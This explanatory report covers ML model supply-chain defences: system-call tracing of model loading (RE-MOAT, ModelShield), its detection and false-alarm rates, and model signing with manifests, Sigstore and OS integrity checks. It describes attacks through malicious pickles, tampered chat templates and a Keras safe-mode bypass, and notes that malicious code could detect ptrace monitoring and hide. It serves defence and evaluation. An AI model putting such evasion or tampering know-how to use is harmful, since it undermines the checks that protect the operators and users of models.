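Ali and Case point out that loading one model can produce thousands of system calls. Nearly all of them are routine, and the help-desk engineers can't read them all, so they need a rule that picks out the ones worth investigating. Researchers have tried searching for actions that attackers often use, and have also tried listing the actions a normal load needs and treating anything else as suspect.

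### A search for four system calls

Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, searched for typical attack behaviour. They loaded 12,973 Hugging Face models in a container and looked through the records for four system calls in particular:

- `socket`, which creates an endpoint for communication
- `connect`, which contacts another program or computer
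- `execve`, which starts a program
- `chmod`, which changes who may read, write or run a file

The search flagged 86 models. One author examined them by hand, and a more experienced author reviewed the judgments. Only 14 were malicious. The other 72 (84%) had opened a harmless socket that let the computer communicate only with itself. *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026) shows the trace of one of these harmless models, which the four-call rule flags.

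At this rate, a scan of the roughly 3.27 million repositories in the GGUF search would raise about 18,000 false alarms. Casey and colleagues also checked 383 randomly chosen models by hand. But if 14 in 12,973 models are malicious, a sample of that size would contain, on average, fewer than one malicious model.

The four-call rule also misses attacks. A malicious model only has to open the file that controls remote logins and write the attacker's key to it, and the attacker can then log in later without a password. Adding file access to the list would not help, because every model opens files when it loads. The engineers need to know which file the model opened and whether a normal load would have done the same.

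### Why models in one framework behave alike

MOAT, a method from June 2026, starts from a list of what normally happens when a model loads. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, by the Politecnico di Milano group that found the six flaws in Keras and Skops, argues that such a list is impractical for most software but practical for models.

They use text editors as a comparison. One editor may legitimately use a folder that another never touches, so a list of normal actions for one would be wrong for the other. Two PyTorch models differ much less in this respect, even if one recognises images and the other writes text. PyTorch's own code handles most of the loading for both, mainly by reading files from the model's folder and the Python installation. The models' calculations differ, but multiplying numbers does not require system calls.

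What counts as normal still depends on the framework and on what it is doing. The researchers therefore write a separate list, called an execution boundary, for each framework in each phase, such as loading a model or inference (using the model to produce answers). RE-MOAT, their working version, has five boundaries: loading and inference for PyTorch and Keras, and inference for TensorFlow. Each has 4 to 21 entries, but many entries appear in several lists, so there are only 27 distinct entries.

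Let *A* be all the actions a program could take and *E* the expected ones, so the unexpected actions are *U* = *A* − *E*. The researchers define the malicious actions, *M*, as a subset of *U*. A good boundary makes *U* only slightly larger than *M*, because the harmless actions in *U* cause false alarms. This definition is sound only if no expected action is harmful, so the method will miss any attack that uses only actions in *E*.

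Nambiar and colleagues found that the frequency of system calls differs between models for different tasks, such as generating and classifying text. This does not contradict MOAT, which checks what a model does but not how often. Nambiar and colleagues' tool, DynaHug, learns what harmless models for the same task do and how often, and they report an F1 score of up to 0.996. In a test by Ali and Case, DynaHug flagged all 336 files, 252 of which were harmless. It had been trained on text-generation models, while the files covered many other tasks. The test therefore does not measure DynaHug's best performance, but it shows that a learned profile can fail badly on unfamiliar models.

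### The list for a PyTorch load

Because RE-MOAT's actions include the file involved, reading `model.pt` and reading `/etc/passwd`, which lists a computer's user accounts, are different actions. So are reading `model.pt` and writing to it. The boundary for loading a PyTorch model is short:

| Action | What the list permits |
|---|---|
| Read files | Files in the Python installation and the model's folder |
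| Change files | PyTorch's own temporary files for loading |
| Use devices | The program's normal output and error messages |
| Change the process's own state | Anything |
| Get system information | The time |
| Use the network, or start a process or program | Nothing |

The Keras list is longer. For example, it allows a load to run `uname`, a program that reports the operating system's name and version, from four fixed locations. Running any other program would still cause an alert.

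To write the lists, the researchers first generated 600 harmless models, 100 in each of six groups:

- complete PyTorch models made only from built-in parts
- weights for PyTorch models with custom classes
- weights for models from Torchvision, PyTorch's image library
- Keras models in the `.keras` format
- Keras models in the older `.h5` format
- TensorFlow models in the SavedModel format

They ran these models and recorded what each model did, then did the same with about 1,000 models from Hugging Face, which might use parts of a framework that the generated models did not. An analyst examined each new action to see why the framework needed it and whether an attacker could abuse it if it were allowed. If an entry was too broad, the analyst could narrow it, for example by allowing individual files instead of a whole folder.

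Without this review, the actions of any malicious model among the 1,000 from Hugging Face would have gone into the list, and an attack would have counted as normal. The researchers estimate that an experienced analyst needs ten minutes to three hours per action, and one or two working days to add a framework. They finished the lists before they tested any malicious models.

Before the trace starts, RE-MOAT imports the framework and triggers about 20 one-time setup steps that libraries run on first use, such as checking for a graphics processor. One of these is the network check in urllib, a Python library for internet access, which opens the kind of harmless socket that misled the four-call rule. RE-MOAT avoids a false alarm by running this check before tracing begins, not by recognising the socket as harmless, so a library whose setup nobody anticipated could still cause one.

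### One file read and one connection

Suppose the help-desk engineers want to try an older model that comes only as a pickle. They download it to `/models/trial/pytorch_model.bin` on an isolated test machine and load it with RE-MOAT. After the start signal, RE-MOAT calls `torch.load`, which has to read the file:

1. The process makes the system call `openat` with the file's path and a request to read it. RE-MOAT pauses the process before the operating system opens the file.
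2. RE-MOAT translates the call into the action "read a file" and keeps the path.
3. The path is inside the model's folder, which the list permits, so the process continues and RE-MOAT logs no violation.

Now suppose the pickle also contains a hidden instruction to contact an attacker's server:

1. The process calls `socket`, and RE-MOAT pauses it again.
2. RE-MOAT translates the call into "use the network".
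3. The PyTorch list has no entry for the network, so RE-MOAT logs a violation with the call and its details.

The `socket` call does not include the server's address, but the `connect` call that follows does, so the engineers can see from the second violation where the model tried to send data. RE-MOAT then lets the connection go ahead because it only keeps a log. A version meant to protect a server could end the process at the first violation, before any data left the machine.

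The engineers have to download the model before the test. If the files were missing and the loading function fetched them from Hugging Face, that harmless connection would break the same rule.

### Attacks that MOAT had no rules for

The researchers first tested RE-MOAT on 31 proofs of concept, which are attacks that demonstrate a flaw can be exploited. Four came from TensorAbuse, earlier research that misused ordinary TensorFlow operations. Another 23 used eight published flaws, seven in Keras and one in PyTorch. To imitate attacks nobody had seen before, the researchers ran them on old framework versions or switched off the protections that would have stopped them. RE-MOAT detected every attack, though it had no rules written for any of these flaws.

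The last four attacks used a flaw that the researchers had found with RE-MOAT. Some harmless Keras models contained a layer called `TFSMLayer`, and the traces showed that Keras was loading a separate TensorFlow model for it. TensorFlow models can also carry attacks, so an attacker could use the layer to bypass Keras's safe mode. The Keras team confirmed the flaw, which it already knew about internally.

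The 31 attacks used different flaws but had only four goals among them: to plant a Python file that replaces a common library, to steal a file, to reveal the victim's network address, or to add a key for remote login. Some attacks achieved only part of a goal because the flaw allowed no more. All four goals involve writing files or using the network, which the lists tightly restrict. The test is therefore good evidence that RE-MOAT can detect familiar kinds of harm when they come through an unfamiliar flaw, but weaker evidence that it can detect other kinds.

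Ali and Case found much the same with ModelShield, which compares system calls with 195 attack patterns. It detected all 29 disguised attacks in their test, including five pickles in compressed files that all four ordinary scanners missed. The disguises changed how the harmful code reached Python but not what it did afterwards.

### The test on 77,974 Hugging Face models

For the largest test, the researchers collected PyTorch and Keras files from 40,162 Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025. Leaving out files larger than 16 GiB left 88,789. The researchers also excluded 10,815 files that needed software they had not installed, because a model that stops with an error may never reach its harmful code. RE-MOAT traced the loading of the other 77,974 files and flagged 23.

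The researchers examined all 23 by hand and concluded that every one was malicious, so they report a false-alarm rate of zero. They do not describe a similar check of any of the 77,951 models that RE-MOAT passed. The test therefore provides good evidence about false alarms but very little about malicious models that RE-MOAT missed.

"Malicious" here describes what a file did, which ranged from running operating-system commands to giving an outsider control of the computer. It does not necessarily mean the publisher intended harm. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face. Many were probably experiments, since at least 31 had "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, and Ali and Case describe only two as real-world malware. The MOAT researchers' 23 malicious models may also include experiments.

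To look for misses, Ali and Case ran several ordinary scanners on 10,000 of the models and examined the 565 that at least one scanner flagged. Eight were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their harmful code could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing more with it. This check could find only attacks that some scanner recognised, so ModelShield may have missed more.

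### The dispute over 21 models

The researchers' third test used the collection of pickle models from the PickleBall study. They removed three malicious models that worked only on Windows and relabelled another as harmless because it contained no attack, which left 254 harmless models and 80 malicious ones.

They then relabelled another 21 as harmless because the files could not damage a computer. Eighteen only displayed a message, and one stopped with an error before its code ran. Another prepared harmful code without running it, and the last tried to run a file that was missing. The results depend heavily on this choice:

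| Tool | False alarms, MOAT's labels (of 275) | Missed, MOAT's labels (of 59) | False alarms, earlier labels (of 254) | Missed, earlier labels (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 35 | 5 | 16 | 7 |
| Casey and colleagues' tracer | 1 | 17 | 1 | 38 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | 117 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| PickleBall | 73 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| Fickling | 117 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| RE-MOAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |

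RE-MOAT made no mistakes when scored against the researchers' new labels. Against the earlier labels, it missed 21 of the 80 malicious models. PickleBall, Fickling and the weights-only loader each had 21 more false alarms under the new labels, because all three blocked the 21 disputed files.

Both sets of labels are defensible, but they suit different decisions. Help-desk engineers checking whether a load damaged their server can count a file that displayed a message as harmless. The earlier labels are better for choosing a model, because the engineers should avoid a file whose publisher has already shown that it can run code on the computers of people who load the file.

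The comparison also favoured RE-MOAT because the researchers installed the extra libraries that the models needed and adjusted RE-MOAT to prepare them before tracing, but ran Casey and colleagues' tracer exactly as released. This probably made little difference to the false alarms, since the older tracer raised only one. The 59 malicious models, like PickleBall's 84, are too few to show that a tool misses nothing.

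ModelShield also had no false alarms on nearly the same set of files, but it missed 37 of 84 harmful models. Four of those 37 wrote files such as `p0wn3d.txt` to places that ModelShield does not treat as sensitive. RE-MOAT caught such models because its list of permitted actions allows almost no file writing. A list of permitted actions can detect harm that nobody has described in advance, but it depends more on including every normal action.

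### How many false alarms could remain?

If the loads are independent, finding no false alarms among 77,974 models is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any true false-alarm rate from zero up to about one in 26,000. When the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarm in *n* loads is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The upper limit here is therefore about 3/77,974.

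Over 3.27 million repositories, that upper limit would mean about 126 false alarms, which a hub could manage. If each took an hour to investigate, one analyst could finish in just over three weeks. By the same crude scaling, the scan would also find about 965 malicious models, so nearly nine in ten alerts would be correct.

The calculation assumes one file per repository, but the researchers often took several. Counting the 40,162 repositories as the trials instead raises the upper limit to about 244 false alarms.

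It also assumes that the files are independent. Many people publish every copy of a model that they save during training, and these copies will behave almost identically when loaded. If the 77,974 files were equivalent to only 10,000 independent ones, the limit would be about 980.

The calculation also assumes that the other repositories resemble the ones in the test. The test excluded the 12% of files that needed extra software, and unusual software might do things that are not on the list. Many of the 3.27 million repositories use formats that RE-MOAT does not support.

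For a single company, the dependence between loads matters more than the false-alarm rate. If the help-desk company had 50 servers that each restarted once a day, they would more likely have either no false alarms or the same one at every restart, because they all load the same model with the same software, than the roughly 0.7 a year that the upper limit suggests.

### Harm that the trace does not show

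A loading trace ends when the loading function returns, so it can't show harm that begins later, as in the four TensorAbuse attacks. RE-MOAT detected these attacks because the researchers also traced inference. The large test on Hugging Face covered only loading, so the 23 malicious models it found can't be used to estimate how common delayed attacks are.

Tracing inference helps only if the test triggers the attack. ModelShield gives each model an artificial input, such as a random image or a sequence of tokens, and stops within five minutes. Ali and Case acknowledge that it can miss code that waits longer or responds only to particular inputs. Testing the help-desk model with a few random tokens would probably miss a trigger phrase chosen by an attacker.

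Whether harmful code runs may also depend on the computer. ModelShield first missed five malicious models because the test machine lacked packages they needed, then caught all five once the packages were installed. It missed another four because they targeted Windows and the test ran on Linux. A company should therefore record a model as untested if it stopped with an error, and test models on a machine as similar as possible to the servers that will use them.

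A malicious model could also check whether it is being monitored and do nothing harmful if it is. RE-MOAT uses ptrace, and a program can detect that it is being traced with ptrace. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* includes no defence against this and does not claim that RE-MOAT would resist an attacker who tried to evade it. Nambiar and colleagues likewise assume that attackers do not try to detect the trace. Ali and Case use eBPF partly because the monitored program can't detect it, though the program may still be able to tell a test machine from a busy server.

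The MOAT researchers knew of no published model that used these tricks. This is somewhat reassuring, but studies that find malicious models by monitoring them would be less likely to catch one that hid from monitors.

Malicious code can do some kinds of harm using only permitted actions. Under the PyTorch list, a load can change anything in its own process, so code in a pickle could alter the model's weights in memory without making an unusual system call. The researchers deliberately left attacks on a model's answers out of MOAT's scope. The code could also read passwords the service already holds in memory, but it would then have to send them somewhere. RE-MOAT would detect that connection only if it happened before tracing stopped.

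The list does catch one way of changing a model's behaviour. Code that rewrote the chat template in the model's folder during loading would violate the list, which permits reading from that folder but not writing to it.

### When the framework changes

A new version of PyTorch may read a file or start a process that no earlier version did. That action would be missing from the list, so RE-MOAT would flag every model that triggered it.

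The researchers tested PyTorch 2.5.1 and 2.9.1, and Keras 3.8 and 3.12, without having to change any list. They also installed ten extra dependencies for the PickleBall models, and the lists worked once RE-MOAT prepared these libraries before tracing. This suggests that changes will be infrequent, but it does not rule them out.

When an update does cause false alarms, the independence assumption fails, because one new action can affect every model in the framework. Engineers would notice quickly, since models that passed the day before would all fail for the same reason. They could then run the new version on the test machine and review the action before updating the servers.

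Under pressure to restart the service, they might instead permit the action without finding out why the framework needs it. If the update contained an attacker's code, they would have added the attack to the list of normal actions. MOAT assumes that the framework is trustworthy, so it does not protect against this mistake.

### Testing a model and monitoring a live service

The researchers evaluated RE-MOAT only as a scanner on a separate machine. A tool that only keeps a log is acceptable there, because the machine should contain nothing worth stealing. ModelShield takes longer, with a median of 12.3 seconds per model, because it also runs the model. One copy could check about 4,856 models a day, so 100 copies could check 3.27 million in about a week.

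A live service is harder to monitor than an isolated test because it does other work while a model loads. The help-desk server may be sending log messages, contacting a customer database and answering requests. All of these can use the network, and a list made for an isolated load would treat them as violations. The monitor has to identify which actions come from the model, but RE-MOAT doesn't do this. Its false-alarm rate of zero therefore can't be assumed to hold on a live server.

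ModelShield partly solves this problem by labeling each system call with the loading or inference operation that caused it and passing the label on to any new process. It used these labels to trace an attack by `lqc_model`, which an unknown publisher had uploaded to Hugging Face in March 2026. The repository was presented as containing a Qwen2 model, which should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weight file was only 10.2 kilobytes. Loading the model started a chain of processes that ended with a command shell connecting to an outside server. The model had been on the site for three days, with 108 downloads, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it.

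Ali and Case kept ModelShield running on new Hugging Face uploads until 19 August 2026 and found another 105 malicious models. ModelShield detected one of them within an hour of upload, but the model had already been downloaded 126 times. Ali and Case were still scanning models on their own machines, so ModelShield's accuracy on a busy server also remains unknown.

Stopping the process at every violation would also be riskier on live servers, because one false alarm after an update could keep all 50 from starting.

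For now, the help-desk company would do better to trace each new model on a test machine and use simpler rules on its servers, such as the ban on command shells. The test result applies only to the exact files that machine loaded, so the company also needs to confirm that its servers load the same files.

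## What do a matching digest and a valid signature prove?

The help-desk company can use digests to confirm that its servers load the same files it traced on the test machine. A signature can show who released the files, which helps the company reject a copy that someone altered before the download.

### The digest of one file

The usual hash function is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, written as 64 characters. If an attacker changes one word in a chat template, about half of the digest's bits change. Building a harmful file with the same digest as an existing harmless one would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, more than any computer could make. A dishonest publisher who wanted to prepare two files with the same digest, one for reviewers and one for users, would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is also too many for any computer.

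These figures apply to the whole digest. The digest of the help-desk model's first weight file begins with `b6d4b6e8`, and an engineer might compare only those eight characters. They hold 32 bits, so for a small file an attacker could match them after about 4.3 billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can make in a few hours. A program should compare all 64 characters.

In practice, two files with the same full digest are identical. How useful a match is depends on where the expected digest came from. If the engineers copy it from the hub's page when they download the file, an intruder who controls the hub can replace both the file and the digest, and the digests will still match. If the engineers recorded it when they tested the model, a match shows that they are still running what they tested.

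### A manifest for the whole model

The help-desk model has eleven files, and a manifest lists the name and digest of each. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that goes through a model's folder in alphabetical order and combines the files' digests into one for the whole model. To save time, the tool can split a large file into chunks *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, normally of 1 gigabyte each, and hash several at once. The file's digest is then *H*(*H*(*C*₁) ‖ … ‖ *H*(*C*ₙ)), where *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Changing any chunk changes that chunk's digest and therefore the file's.

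In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) recommends a single signed manifest for all of a model's files. If each file were signed separately, there would be more signatures to check, and files from different versions could be mixed. For example, an attacker could combine a publisher's current weights with an old, flawed template, and both would have genuine signatures.

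A manifest protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other small files that publishers often leave out when they sign a model's weights. Signing the complete release and checking it when the model is used would prevent the attack, but the paper reports that publishers on open hubs rarely do this because they expect users will want to edit the templates.

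The checking program must also reject any file in the folder that the manifest doesn't list. Otherwise, an attacker could add a `None.py`, as in one of the Diffusers flaws, and every listed file would still match.

### Keys and identities

Someone who can edit a model's files can usually also edit a manifest stored beside them, but a digital signature makes that edit detectable. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, which it keeps secret, and shares a public key that anyone can use to check that the signature matches the manifest. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a different manifest. Because the manifest contains every file's digest, one short signature covers all 15 gigabytes of the help-desk model.

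A public key is only a number, so users also need to know whose it is. An attacker could sign an altered model with a new key pair, and the signature would be mathematically valid. A certificate links a public key to a named person, organisation or account, but users can rely on that link only if they trust the issuer.

A publisher that uses the same private key for years has to protect it all that time, because a thief could sign malicious models with it. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation of the open-source signing tool, includes support for keys held in special hardware, which makes them harder to copy. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, instead uses each key only once. As Meiklejohn and colleagues describe it, signing a model takes five steps:

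1. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a token that confirms the login.
2. The publisher's computer creates a new pair of keys.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the publisher's account. The certificate is typically valid for only ten minutes.
4. The computer signs the model's digest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log.
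5. Rekor adds an entry and returns a proof that it has done so. The publisher puts this proof online with the signature and the model, and no longer needs the private key.

The user has to tell the checking program which identity to expect. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes both the publisher's identity and the login provider as settings. If the help-desk engineers accepted any valid Sigstore signature, they would accept one from anybody with a Google account.

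### The public log

Rekor is a public list of signatures that accepts new entries but is designed to make any removal or change detectable. It stores its entries in a Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs to produce new digests, then pairs those in turn, until one digest represents the whole log. To prove that it holds an entry, Rekor supplies the neighbouring digest at each level, and the user's program recomputes the top digest. A log with a billion entries has about 30 levels, so the proof is about a kilobyte.

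The log entry also shows that the publisher signed while the ten-minute certificate was still valid. This matters because the certificate will have expired by the time most users download the model.

Meiklejohn and colleagues took the idea from Certificate Transparency, a similar log for website certificates that was introduced after the 2011 hack of the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar. Website owners can use that log to discover false certificates, though it does not stop a certificate authority from issuing them. Similarly, a model's publisher can search Rekor for signatures that it did not make. If the publisher doesn't check, users may continue to trust a false signature even though it is publicly logged.

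### One changed file

Suppose `example-lab`, the publisher in the earlier sample record, signs a manifest of all eleven files, and the help-desk company accepts signatures only from that publisher's account. An attacker then adds the fraudulent refund instruction to `tokenizer_config.json`, which changes the file's digest. The table shows the result of each check if the company runs it separately.

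| What the attacker does | Is the signer `example-lab`? | Does the signature fit the manifest? | Do the files match the manifest? | Trace in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the file | Yes | Yes | **No** | None |
| Edits the file and the manifest | Yes | **No** | Yes | None |
| Edits both and signs from another account | **No** | Yes | Yes | An entry under the other account |
| Edits both and signs from `example-lab`'s stolen account | Yes | Yes | Yes | An entry that `example-lab` did not make |

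In the first row, the other ten files still match, so the engineers know which file to examine. If `example-lab` had signed only the weights, the edit would have passed every check.

An attacker using a stolen account can pass all of these checks, and only the log can reveal the attack. Such thefts are realistic, since Meiklejohn and colleagues cite the discovery of 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens in 2023. A token that lets someone upload models doesn't always let them sign models too, but it could if hubs sign every upload automatically.

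An intruder on the help-desk server might also change the company's settings so that the checking program accepts a different signer or skips the check. The company should therefore keep the program and its settings where the service's account can't change them.

### OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for these signatures in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) states that one signature can cover weights, configuration, tokenizers and datasets. The signature is stored in a separate file, so publishers can sign models in any format without altering them.

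Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains how this file is built. The manifest is a statement in the in-toto format. An envelope holds the statement and its signature together, so users don't have to keep track of two files. The Sigstore bundle wraps the envelope and adds what a program needs to check the signature, such as the certificate.

OMS lets publishers sign through Sigstore or use a company's own certificates, self-signed certificates, or plain keys with no certificate. Anyone can create a self-signed certificate with any name on it, so users have to get the genuine one from a source they trust. The help-desk engineers therefore can't tell from the mere presence of an OMS signature whether anyone confirmed the signer's identity or whether the signature appears in a public log.

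### Who signs models?

NVIDIA is the largest publisher known to sign its models. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has used OMS to sign every model it publishes in NGC, its model hub, since March 2025. It signs each one just before publication. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release. A signature made at publication would then cover the altered version.

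One of NVIDIA's examples is a signed copy of Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained. Users check the signature against NVIDIA's certificate, so a valid signature shows that they have the copy NVIDIA published, but not that this copy matches Meta's original.

NVIDIA's instructions tell users to download the model, its signature and the certificate from NGC. An intruder who controlled all three could sign a malicious model and supply a matching certificate, and the check would succeed. Users can avoid this by obtaining the certificate once, confirming it through another channel, and keeping their own copy.

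Other hubs are in a weaker position. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Google's hub Kaggle among those that have integrated OMS, but elsewhere calls the work an experiment and a prototype. The prototype automatically signs each upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity. Signing would take almost no effort, but an attacker who took over an account could produce valid signatures just by uploading files. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their commits with keys they manage themselves. Based on research from 2023 and 2024, Meiklejohn and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of its models use this feature.

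Few companies that run models seem to check signatures automatically. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that publishers such as NVIDIA sign models, but enforcing the signature check when a service downloads a model is still manual. Red Hat distributes a tool that can add the check to a service, but an administrator has to select which services it covers.

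The model the help-desk company chose from Hugging Face probably has no signature. After testing the model, the company can still make and sign its own manifest and have every server check it. This would show that the servers run the files the company approved, but not who made them.

### When a valid signature is misleading

Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model only for users who already know that the publisher signs its models, have a reliable way to identify the publisher, and refuse anything unsigned. For other users, the hub could remove the signature and offer the altered model as an unsigned one. Most would see nothing unusual, because most models have no signature. CoSAI's claim that signing means this risk is "completely eliminated" is therefore too strong.

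A signed model can also be harmful because its publisher deliberately made it harmful or unknowingly used poisoned data. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that users cannot learn from a signature alone what a model does or how its publisher produced it.

For this reason, CoSAI wants publishers to sign more kinds of claim. An integrity claim states that a model has a certain digest, which the user can check by hashing the files. A provenance claim states which process and data produced the model. A property claim might state the model's score in a safety test. The signature shows who made a provenance or property claim and that nobody has altered it since, but the claim may still be false. CoSAI argues that users who discover a false claim can stop trusting the signer. That deters established companies more than it deters an attacker who can open a new account.

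Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that a publisher release a short cryptographic commitment to its training data, which would make its claim about what the model was trained on harder to change later. The publisher could then prove whether a particular document was in the set without revealing the rest. Users would still have to trust that the publisher trained the model on the data it committed to. Cryptographic proofs of training exist for smaller models, but the researchers found none shown to work for the largest models.

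*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses trusted hardware and transparency logs to record each stage from training to deployment. This gives users better evidence of which steps took place, but a model trained on poisoned data would still be poisoned, however carefully its training was recorded.

A signature also stops applying when someone changes a model for legitimate reasons. For example, the publisher's signature doesn't cover compressed copies. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this problem a "verifiability gap". *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that services may combine a model with adapters (small sets of extra weights) and prompt templates while it is running. Each part may have a valid signature even though nobody signed the combination. CoSAI proposes that whoever changes a model should sign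 the result and link it to the original's signature.

Signatures don't show how a file reached the user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that if a publisher signs a file through Sigstore and uploads it to two registries, the signatures are identical. A company that allows downloads only from its internal registry therefore can't rely on these signatures to enforce that rule.

### What checking costs

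Hashing takes nearly all the time. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured the times on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory. The sizes in the table include every file in each model's repository.

| Model | Size | Time to hash | Speed | Extra time to sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27 GB | 0.97 seconds | 28 GB per second | 0.48 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 GB | 1.05 seconds | 29 GB per second | 0.43 seconds |
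| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 2.8 minutes | 1.6 GB per second | 0.90 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes | 1.2 GB per second | 0.61 seconds |

The 70B model is about nine times the size of the 8B model but took about 160 times as long. The researchers explain that Linux had kept parts of the smaller files in memory, whereas files larger than the memory had to be read from disk. The times for the two small models are therefore too short for a server that has just started. At 1.2 gigabytes per second, hashing the help-desk model would take about 13 seconds. Checking the signature itself added about 6 milliseconds and needed no internet connection.

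These measurements suggest that signing is fast enough for a model the size of the help-desk's, though some people object that it takes too long. That objection is harder to dismiss for the largest models, especially if a company starts many copies a day and hashes every one from disk. Some people also object that the tools are still too unsettled to adopt.

Kliukovkin found a faster method for services that download the model each time they start. Hashing the bytes as they arrived added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas reading the finished files again added up to 53%. For a 140-gigabyte model that took 40.7 minutes to download, 0.1% is about two and a half seconds. However, the faster method checks the bytes before the service uses them, so it would miss changes made to the files on the disk afterwards.

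### Between the check and the load

Kliukovkin describes this risk in KServe, widely used software for running models on groups of servers. A separate program downloads the model into a shared folder and exits before the model server starts. Even if that program checked the files, another program with access to the folder could alter them afterwards. When only the model server restarts, the download program doesn't run again, so the server reads the folder without a new check. Kliukovkin has proposed adding digest and signature checks to KServe, but the proposal was still under review in July 2026 and would not eliminate the risk completely.

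If the help-desk company had checked its model only after downloading it, it would also have missed Tuesday's edit to the template before Thursday's restart. CoSAI therefore recommends checking a model both after download and immediately before loading it. The second check shortens the interval between checking and loading from days to seconds. An attacker who already has a program running on the server may need only a fraction of a second to change the model, as the Diffusers flaws showed for a different kind of check.

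Linux itself can do the check as a program reads the file. One such feature, fs-verity, divides a file into small blocks, usually of 4 kilobytes, and builds a Merkle tree from their digests. It then makes the file's contents read-only. Whenever the system reads a block from the disk, it checks the block against the tree and reports an error if they don't match. This spreads the work of checking over the normal reading of the file. Each 4-kilobyte block of the tree holds 128 digests, so the tree is about 1/127 the size of the file, or roughly 120 megabytes for the help-desk model.

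An intruder can't edit a file protected by fs-verity but may be able to delete it and put another in its place. So after opening the file, the service has to get its fs-verity digest from Linux and compare it with a trusted value. This digest differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same file, so the company would need to record both in its own signed manifest.

When a program opens a file, Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can record the file's digest or refuse access if the digest or signature is wrong, depending on the administrator's rules. The rules have to include the model's folder. Common rules cover programs, plus files that the administrator's account opens, so they would miss a chat template that `svc-helpdesk` reads. IMA normally hashes the whole file the first time a program opens it, which delays loading large weight files, but newer versions of Linux let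 it use the fs-verity digest instead.

Both features depend on the operating system, so an intruder who controls it can disable them or falsify their results. Hardware attestation makes this harder to hide. Many servers have a security chip called a TPM, which keeps a running digest of what the system has measured. When IMA records a new file, the chip replaces its current value *V* with *H*(*V* ‖ *d*), where *d* is the digest of the new record. An intruder can't reverse this calculation to remove an earlier record. The chip can sign its current value with a key that never leaves it, and another machine can then check the signed value against IMA's list and the list against the model's manifest.

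If the help-desk server had used IMA and a TPM on Thursday, the monitoring machine would have received evidence that the service had opened a `tokenizer_config.json` with the wrong digest. The attestation would not have stopped the service from loading the file unless the company withheld something the service needed, such as a database password, until the digest matched the expected value.

Some processors can also run a program in protected memory that even the server's administrator can't read. Kliukovkin reports that KServe supports encrypted models and decrypts them only in this protected memory. Encryption keeps the model secret, but the company still needs a separate check that it is the right model. File checks no longer cover the weights once they are in a graphics processor's memory, where code running in the same service could change them without changing the files on disk.

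### What eight governments ask for

The March 2026 joint guidance from security agencies in Australia, New Zealand and six other countries recommends that organisations check models with digests or signatures. It also recommends keeping a registry of the specific versions that an organisation has verified, tested and approved, and running new tests on each version before anyone uses it. This registry would be a good place for the help-desk company to keep the signed manifests.

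The guidance is less strict than CoSAI about when to check. It recommends that organisations validate models when they retrieve them and then monitor their performance continuously. The help-desk company could follow this advice and still load Tuesday's altered template, because the change came after retrieval and would affect performance only when a customer asked about refunds.

The agencies also suggest reproducible builds, in which a developer releases a model's components and instructions so that users can build it themselves and compare digests. This is rarely practical for training a large model, because most users cannot afford to repeat the training, and small differences in the order of calculations can slightly change the weights and therefore the digest. It is more realistic for compression, if the tool always produces the same output from the same input. The help-desk engineers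 could then compress the publisher's signed original themselves and check that the result matched a volunteer's compressed copy.

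## What does tracking versions reveal that a single check does not?

A signed manifest lets the help-desk company confirm that its servers load the version it tested. But publishers keep changing their models, and other people copy them. If a version turns out to be harmful, the engineers need to know when it appeared, which machines loaded it and which version to go back to.

### What a pin fixes

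Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository managed by Git, a version-control system. Each commit has a 40-character identifier. The label `main` points to the newest commit and moves whenever the publisher adds one. If the help-desk service requests `example-lab/assistant-7b` without specifying a commit, the library fetches the one `main` points to at that time.

Two servers with identical settings can run different models. If the publisher changes the model on Wednesday, a server that last restarted on Tuesday still has the old version in memory, while a server that restarts on Thursday downloads the new one.

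The engineers pin the model by setting the loading function's `revision` option to a full commit identifier. The option also accepts `main` or a tag such as `v1.0`, but the publisher can move either to a different commit, so neither pins the model.

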